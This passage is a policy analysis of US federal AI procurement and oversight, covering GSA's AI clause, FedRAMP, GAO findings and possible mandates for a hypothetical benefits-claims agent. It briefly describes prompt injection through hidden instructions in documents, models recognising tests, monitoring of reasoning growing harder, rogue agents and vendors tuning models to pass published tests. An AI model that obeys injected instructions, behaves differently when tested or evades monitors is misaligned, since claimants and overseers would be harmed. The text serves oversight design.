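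GSA made a bigger concession on subcontractors. The June draft sorted suppliers into four roles, such as developer and operator, each with its own flowdown clause. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked GSA to revise this, and Nvidia argued that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The final clause drops the four roles and applies to subcontractors that handle government data.

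The definition of that data was also in dispute. Megan Petersen of the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, wanted the definition to exclude metadata and logs, according to Washington Technology's *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (2026). GSA excluded technical information that the system generates and the contractor's own underlying material. A log that reveals what officials are working on may still need protection as government usage context.

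Petersen also wanted the definition to follow commercial practice. GSA conceded little on companies' commercial terms. Contracts in its catalog typically include those terms, as *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* explains, but the clause prevails when the two conflict. That seems necessary, since a company could otherwise use its standard terms to cancel the clause's data protections.

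The most contested requirement in the March draft was political neutrality. Companies would have had to make AI that "does not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas", and the draft gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of such a dogma. The final clause drops most of this language but still lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content" and ask how a company tests for bias. GSA couldn't remove the subject completely because the president's order still applies.

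Will (2026) reported mixed reactions in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, welcomed the change and called the original requirement unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought that an official could still use the accuracy language to pressure a company, but that the shorter clause made this harder.

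McSherry's concern matters more because the government can now suspend an LLM at any time, whereas the earlier drafts tied suspension to performance problems. The 25% cap limits the removal costs a company owes (to $500,000 on a $2 million order), but not the business it loses through a suspension.

GSA also narrowed the rights it sought to use companies' AI. The March draft would have given the government a license for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred an AI system from refusing tasks because of the company's own policies. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) notes that this draft came after the government's public break with Anthropic. The June draft limited the license to the purposes and features in the contract.

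In another June concession, GSA agreed that companies don't have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets, which may make agencies' safety work harder. The March draft had let agencies request information for the impact assessments that OMB requires for high-impact AI, but only if it was in existing commercial documents. A company that had never tested its model on benefit claims would not have had to run those tests.

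### FedRAMP's priority track for AI

A company selling AI as a cloud service must also pass FedRAMP's security review. In August 2025, FedRAMP began prioritizing conversational AI services meant for routine use by federal workers, which let those services join the second 20x pilot without having been in the first.

Priority gets a company reviewed sooner, but the FedRAMP review still covers only the security of the service, including who can log in, whether the company encrypts data, how quickly it fixes flaws and how it responds to a break-in. The review does not establish whether the model's answers are accurate or its behavior reliable. A chatbot could pass even if it gave the wrong deadline for a benefits appeal in one answer out of 20.

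Some problems involve both security and the AI's behavior. For example, an attacker could hide instructions in a document so that a chatbot summarizing it reveals other files. A review that concentrated on login and encryption could easily miss this weakness, because both could work perfectly during the attack.

Agencies must test a model's performance themselves if the use is high-impact. If an agency has labeled a chatbot not high-impact, neither FedRAMP nor M-25-21's minimum practices require anyone to check its accuracy. GSA's clause gives the government the right to test it, but an agency still needs staff who can design the test and interpret the results.

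### How agencies bought AI

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) provides the best evidence on actual purchases. GAO examined 13 purchases in depth: four each at the Defense Department and Homeland Security, three at Veterans Affairs and two at GSA. It reviewed 44 contracts and agreements that the agencies had signed between September 2018 and February 2025. GAO chose the cases for variety, so they don't show how common each approach is.

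Some agencies decided what they needed and then awarded a contract for it. In other cases, companies offered AI to agencies that had not set specific requirements. Such offers can bring in useful tools quickly, but an agency that never wrote down what a tool should do will find it harder to show that the tool has failed.

Agencies made many AI purchases through ordinary contracts, but sometimes used other agreements to develop more advanced AI. Federal acquisition regulations don't govern those agreements, so a standard clause such as GSA's would not automatically be included.

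Some agencies bought AI as a product, such as software, while others bought it as a service, where the company keeps providing outputs. The company can often change the model behind a service without the agency installing anything, so the contract's rules on notice and testing matter more for a service.

GAO found that agencies faced strategic and program-level challenges in buying AI. It also described concerns from members of Congress and others. Some of these concerns apply to many federal purchases, including trouble monitoring contractors' performance, getting data rights and keeping suppliers in competition. Others are specific to AI, such as companies training models on flawed data or models becoming less reliable over time.

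M-25-22 addresses many of these issues, but OMB issued it two months after the last agreement in GAO's sample. The study therefore can't show whether the memorandum has led to better contracts.

GAO found that agencies were not ready to learn from their purchases. OMB wanted agencies to share what they learned through an online repository that GSA would develop. Officials at all four agencies, including GSA, said they weren't prepared to do so because their own policies did not require them to collect lessons.

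As a result, a contracting officer at one agency could accept a data rights term that had already caused trouble at another. GAO recommended that all four agencies require officials to collect lessons systematically, and all four agreed.

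## Which mandate designs could work for government AI

Federal security mandates have followed six main designs. The table compares them on how specific the task is, whether outsiders can see the result, who verifies it, what happens after a failure, and who pays.

| Design (main example) | How specific? | Can outsiders see the result? | Who verifies? | What follows a failure? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
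| Graded program (FISMA) | Vague: protection must match the risk | Grades, but few details | Inspectors general, every year | A poor grade and recommendations | The agency |
| Flaw list (KEV catalog) | Very: a named flaw and a date | The list, but not each agency's progress | CISA, from scans and dashboard data | No penalty | The agency, with some tools from Homeland Security |
| Fixed settings (email, Microsoft 365) | Very: each setting is on or off | Most email settings, but only 4 of 51 for Microsoft 365 | CISA's scans and tools, with occasional audits | No penalty | The agency, mostly in staff time |
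| Dated architecture (zero trust) | Mixed | Government-wide percentages | GAO, which mostly checked plans | No penalty, and the date has passed | The agency, with some help from a central fund |
| Shared review (FedRAMP) | Fairly, for the company | A public list of certified services | An assessor the company pays, then FedRAMP | The company can lose its certification | The company, and often a sponsoring agency |
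| Central monitoring (CDM) | Fairly: connect the tools and report | Very little | Scanning tools, with reviews by GAO | No penalty | Homeland Security at first, then large agencies |

Agencies made the clearest progress in changing email settings and fixing listed flaws, where a scan could show whether they had done the work. They were slower on tasks that need judgment, such as finding and labeling sensitive data. This record favors specific orders, but an agency can follow a specific order exactly and still miss the most serious danger. That is more likely with AI, because much of the danger comes from how an agency uses it.

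### How AI differs from other software

Suppose a benefits agency that handles 50,000 disability claims a year uses an AI agent to help decide them. An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as opening files, as well as answer questions. This one reads each claim, fetches the person's medical records, compares them with the rules and recommends whether to pay. A claims examiner then makes the decision.

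A serious flaw in a public web server is dangerous almost wherever the server runs, but the harm an AI model could do depends on its task. One agency could use a model for high-stakes work while another uses the same model to draft newsletters. CISA's latest patching order handles a small version of this problem by having each agency determine whether outsiders can reach a flawed machine. The agency's own judgment would matter far more with AI, and an agency can already avoid OMB's safeguards by relabeling a use as not high-impact.

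Models also change often. A company can replace the model behind the claims agent overnight, and the agency's old test results may not apply to the new one. The Office of Management and Budget requires agencies to monitor high-impact AI for such changes and for changes in how staff use the system.

A setting normally gives the same result each time someone checks it, but a model can answer the same question differently on different runs, and it may fail only occasionally. If the agent makes a serious mistake on one claim in 200, a test of 100 claims has about a 61% chance of missing the problem. At 50,000 claims a year, the agent would make that mistake about 250 times.

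Many of these faults can't be patched. Programmers can usually fix a security flaw in a web browser by finding and rewriting the faulty code, but no single line of code causes a model to rely on a misleading sentence in a medical letter. The company can retrain the model or add a filter, but neither is sure to remove the fault. *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that systems for sharing information about flaws have long relied on the assumption that a patch or a new configuration will fix them.

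A model may also recognize that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), reports that Anthropic's investigations found Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to be more aware of their circumstances than its other recent models.

Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model had recognized a test. But cheema objects that the company barely estimated how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction. A test would probably reveal the claims agent's tendency to misread scanned letters whether or not the agent recognized the test. Test awareness is a bigger concern for behavior that a model might avoid when it suspects a test, such as exceeding its permissions.

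The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that tests before deployment are still necessary but can't be the main means of control. It recommends relying more on gradual rollout, live monitoring, incident response and repeated authorization.

No agency appears to have tried a full AI version of any design in the table, so the judgments about how each would work, who should verify it and how agencies might evade it are inferences from the record of cybersecurity mandates.

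### A catalog of AI failures with deadlines

CISA's KEV catalog already covers some of the software around AI models. *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that in September 2026 CISA listed a flaw in LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to AI models. If the claims agent used LiteLLM, the benefits agency would have to patch it. There appears to be no similar list, with deadlines, for failures of the models themselves.

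Senator Mark Warner and his fellow co-chair of the Senate Cybersecurity Caucus introduced a bill to extend the national vulnerability database to AI, according to the news site The Record. The bill would have NIST account for how attacks on AI differ from ordinary hacking.

*Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024), by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, defines an AI "flaw" as any unexpected behavior outside the intent and scope of a model's design. Under this definition, a pattern of wrongly recommended denials could count as a flaw even if no attacker was involved. The paper proposes disclosing flaws through a process modeled on the one for security vulnerabilities.

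*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can send one report about a flaw to many AI developers, databases and security bodies. Before building it, the researchers compared 12 existing ways to report AI problems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Most did not ask for details that developers need to fix a problem, such as the exact version of the model and how the person was using it. The researchers found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw. They concluded that AI flaw reporting is "decades behind" software flaw reporting.

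The chipmaker NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* objects to using the existing CVE system for AI models, arguing that problems such as adversarial prompts and poisoned training data look like vulnerabilities but don't fit the CVE definition. NVIDIA develops AI models, so it has an interest in keeping them off the CVE list. The objection is still reasonable, because a scanner that can find an outdated program on a server can't find a model's tendency to misjudge medical evidence.

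Longpre and colleagues also acknowledge that attackers could use a central collection of unfixed flaws, and that deciding what counts as a flaw involves value judgments about how AI should behave. Their own system doesn't store reports centrally, but a federal catalog would have to.

An AI catalog would therefore probably need its own entry rules. Each entry could include the model and version, the task it fails at, test cases that reproduce the failure, and the action agencies must take. The Record reported that CISA accepts KEV nominations from outside researchers who provide evidence of exploitation. An AI catalog could likewise accept evidence that a failure had affected real work.

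Suppose researchers show that the model behind the claims agent often ignores handwritten notes in scanned medical letters. If an agency uses the model to decide claims, the catalog could give it 14 days to fix the problem, send claims with handwritten notes to staff, or switch the agent off. An agency that uses the model to draft newsletters would not have to do anything. Agencies need the option to switch the agent off because there may be no fix.

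An auditor could run the test cases through the agency's system and check which claims still went to the agent after the deadline. The agency's inspector general would be better placed than CISA to do this, because the work requires access to claims and some knowledge of benefit rules. CISA may also lack the authority to issue such an order, since its directives protect systems from security threats and an inaccurate model isn't necessarily a security threat. OMB could issue the order instead.

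The easiest way to evade the order would be to say that the agent only informs examiners, so the entry doesn't apply. The company could also tune the model to pass the published test cases without fixing the wider problem. Keeping some cases secret would make this harder and give dishonest claimants less information about how to fool the agent.

### Required permissions and logs for AI agents

NIST is already adapting its catalog of security controls to AI. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes "overlays", which are ready-made sets of controls and guidance for a particular kind of system. NIST proposes overlays for several uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents working together.

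In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency also published ten practices for preparing for and responding to incidents involving rogue AI agents. They are voluntary, as reported by Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*. CISA or OMB could turn the parts that are easiest to check into compulsory settings. For the claims agent, these might be:

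- The agent has its own account, so logs distinguish its actions from an examiner's.
- It can open the claim it is working on, but no one else's.
- It cannot send decision letters, change bank details or issue payments.
- The surrounding software logs every file the agent opens, every action it takes and the model version in use.
- A named official can switch the agent off immediately, and staff regularly test that this works.

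A program could read most of these settings, as CISA's tool does for Microsoft 365. CISA could collect the results, and the inspector general could test the settings by telling the agent to change a claimant's bank account number and confirming that the system blocks the change.

This is probably the easiest design to transfer, because the limits work even if the model does something wrong. If a thief hides instructions in a medical letter, the agent might follow them, but it still couldn't redirect a payment. The limits also stay in place when the company changes the model. But they do little to make recommendations accurate, so an agent with exactly the right permissions could still recommend denying valid claims.

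An order should also require records of what the agent did, made by software the agent can't alter, and treat the agent's explanation of its actions as extra evidence. Developers often have one AI system monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes down, but tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute indicate that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

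An order to log AI agents' actions could start with those that affect claimants, to avoid the excess data that OMB's first logging order produced. CISA could also publish the share of agents that meet each requirement, instead of an all-or-nothing count like the one for Microsoft 365.

An agency could evade the order by running the agent through an examiner's account, which would make the agent's actions look like the examiner's. It could also grant itself exceptions that never expire. Evasion would be harder to detect if the examiner's decision became a formality. An examiner who approves 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day spends an average of 2.4 minutes on each, so inspectors should check approval times as well as permissions.

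### A shared model evaluation and a local test

FedRAMP lets agencies share one security review, and a similar arrangement could save them from each testing the same AI model. M-25-21 already directs agencies to reuse "assessments of AI performance". But GAO reviewed AI purchases at four agencies and found that they were missing chances to share good practices on testing requirements. The USDA Office of Inspector General reported that the Agriculture Department was exploring a contract for an outside company to test AI products.

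The shared evaluation could measure things that matter to many agencies, such as how often the model invents facts or obeys instructions hidden in documents. Each agency would then test its own use. The benefits agency could run the agent on 1,000 old claims that senior examiners had carefully re-decided, and compare its errors with those in the original decisions. The table shows hypothetical results.

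| Type of claim | Number of claims | Examiners' errors | Agent's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| With handwritten evidence | 50 | 3 (6%) | 10 (20%) |
| All others | 950 | 47 (5%) | 30 (3%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 40 (4%) |

The agent makes fewer errors than examiners overall, but more than three times as many on claims with handwritten evidence. A shared evaluation would reveal this only if its designers had thought to test handwritten medical notes. After the local test, the agency could use the agent for most claims and leave those with handwritten evidence to staff.

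Auditors could then see the model's shared scores and the agency's error rates for each type of claim and each model version. To avoid FedRAMP's conflict of interest, the government rather than the developer would have to choose and pay the shared evaluator. The inspector general could rerun part of the local test.

A model may recognize a test or change after it, so the agency should also check the agent's work on real claims. Each month, the agency could give a random sample of new claims to experienced examiners who can't see the agent's recommendations, then compare their decisions with the agent's. This takes staff time, but it tests the version of the model in use, on the claims people are currently making.

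Agencies might skip the local test and rely on the shared scores. The risk is serious, since GAO found full monitoring on only three of the eight cloud systems it examined in its 2026 review. An agency could also test only easy claims or leave the work to the company selling the agent. M-25-21 allows an agency without access to the model's code or data to send test data to the company and get the results back. The company would then be testing its own product, so someone at the agency should at least watch.

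### Automatic discovery of AI tools

An agency can't apply these rules to AI it doesn't know about. The USDA Office of Inspector General warned that relying mainly on self-reporting can create "a false sense of security". It was particularly concerned about "shadow AI", AI tools that staff use without approval. The department was exploring a way to flag AI in its security records and planned a purchasing checklist, but neither would detect a free chatbot that an employee opens in a web browser.

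Software could find some of these tools automatically by comparing the inventory with purchase records, sign-in logs, lists of installed programs and network traffic to AI companies. At the benefits agency, it might find that 60 examiners regularly connect to a public chatbot, although the inventory lists only the approved claims agent. Managers could then ask whether the examiners were pasting in claimants' medical records.

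CISA could track the number of mismatches at each agency, and the inspector general could check how the agency explained a sample of them. The software should record that someone used an AI service without storing what they typed, because a central file of employees' prompts could expose claimants' medical details.

However, discovery can find AI tools but can't show what people use them for. If examiners have an approved chatbot for correcting grammar, and some also ask it which claims to deny, the network traffic for both uses will look much the same. AI inside ordinary office software is also hard to spot. Agencies might argue that they don't have to report it, because M-25-21 takes its definition of an AI system from a 2022 law, and that definition excludes common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors.

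An agency could also leave some networks out of the scan, and the scan would miss AI that employees use on their own phones. Discovery would therefore work better as a check on the inventory than as a replacement for it. If an agency reported 20 uses but its network connected to 70 AI services, for example, it would at least have to explain the difference.

### Inspector general grades for AI programs

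Inspectors general could grade AI programs on the same five-level scale they use for security. OMB could add AI questions to the supplemental FISMA metrics, which change from year to year, rather than create a new evaluation. The fiscal 2026 audit of CIGIE's systems still used 20 core and five supplemental metrics, so there would be room for a few AI questions.

The benefits agency might be at level 2 if it had a written policy on testing the agent, and at level 3 if it consistently tested each new model version. To reach level 4, it would also have to track how often appeals overturn decisions based on the agent's recommendations, and change its process if the rate rises.

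Grades can cover problems that a settings check would miss, such as no one being in charge. The Energy Department's inspector general reported in December 2025 that the agency had no department-wide framework for governing AI and cybersecurity, according to MeriTalk. A low grade would draw attention to this, but the FISMA record gives little reason to expect the grade alone would lead the department to fix it.

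Agencies could improve their grades by labeling fewer uses as high-impact, which would leave auditors less to examine. FedScoop found in April 2026 that the National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses. GSA's inventory didn't classify its uses by risk at all. These agencies may have no such uses, but no one can confirm that from their inventories.

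Auditors should therefore choose their samples from all of an agency's AI uses, including those it considers low-risk. If the benefits agency said its agent only informed examiners, an auditor could check how often examiners rejected the agent's advice and whether they had opened the medical records before deciding. An examiner may agree with the agent 99% of the time because its advice is good, but one who does so without ever opening the records is not making an independent decision.

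Inspectors general may not have the staff for this. *Oversight diminished* (2026), an analysis by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, found that inspectors general in Cabinet departments are completing fewer audits and investigations. If they can take on only a little more work, they would probably achieve more by testing a few important AI uses than by grading every agency's whole program.

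### Whether more mandates would help

Agencies already have officials who sign authorizations, software that reads settings, and auditors who know where to find the records. Extending these to AI would be quicker than building a separate system, and NIST's overlays take this approach. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that without stronger safeguards, some of the riskiest federal tools would lack "real oversight", exposing the public to harm and wasting money on failed projects.

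The security record also shows that agencies don't always follow mandates. Agriculture's own regulations had required an authorization to operate for every system since 2014, yet the department put most of its AI uses into operation without one. The same officials could have overlooked another order too. This suggests that OMB should check whether agencies follow existing rules before it issues new ones.

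Others worry that rules will keep useful AI from the people it could help. The Office of Management and Budget takes this view in M-25-21, where it tells agencies to "cut down on bureaucratic bottlenecks" and to use existing processes where possible. Delay can do harm. If the claims agent would shorten the average wait by 30 days, a new rule that delayed it by six months would make about 25,000 people each wait 30 days longer for a decision.

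Using a faulty agent would also do harm. If it led examiners to wrongly deny an extra 1% of all claims, about 250 people would lose benefits in the same six months, at least until they appealed. People could reasonably disagree about which outcome is worse. But without a local test, the agency wouldn't know whether the agent caused more wrongful denials or fewer. Delay is therefore a weak argument against testing. It is a better argument against requiring long documents that nobody reads, or against making the newsletter tool meet the same standard as the claims agent.

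M-25-21 offers some ways to limit delays. It calls for safeguards proportionate to the risk and encourages agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses. If three offices used the same AI agent for similar claims, they could share most of the paperwork and test only the differences.

The agency could also start by giving the agent 5% of claims for three months. Some people would get faster decisions while the agency collected evidence on about 625 cases. That would be enough to reveal a common fault, but a fault that affects one claim in 200 would turn up only about three times, so staff would have to keep checking after the agent took on more work.

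Agencies could use such a trial to avoid M-25-21's safeguards, because the memo exempts limited pilots and sets no maximum length for them. OMB could close this gap by requiring every pilot to have a published end date, after which the agency must either apply the safeguards or switch the AI off.
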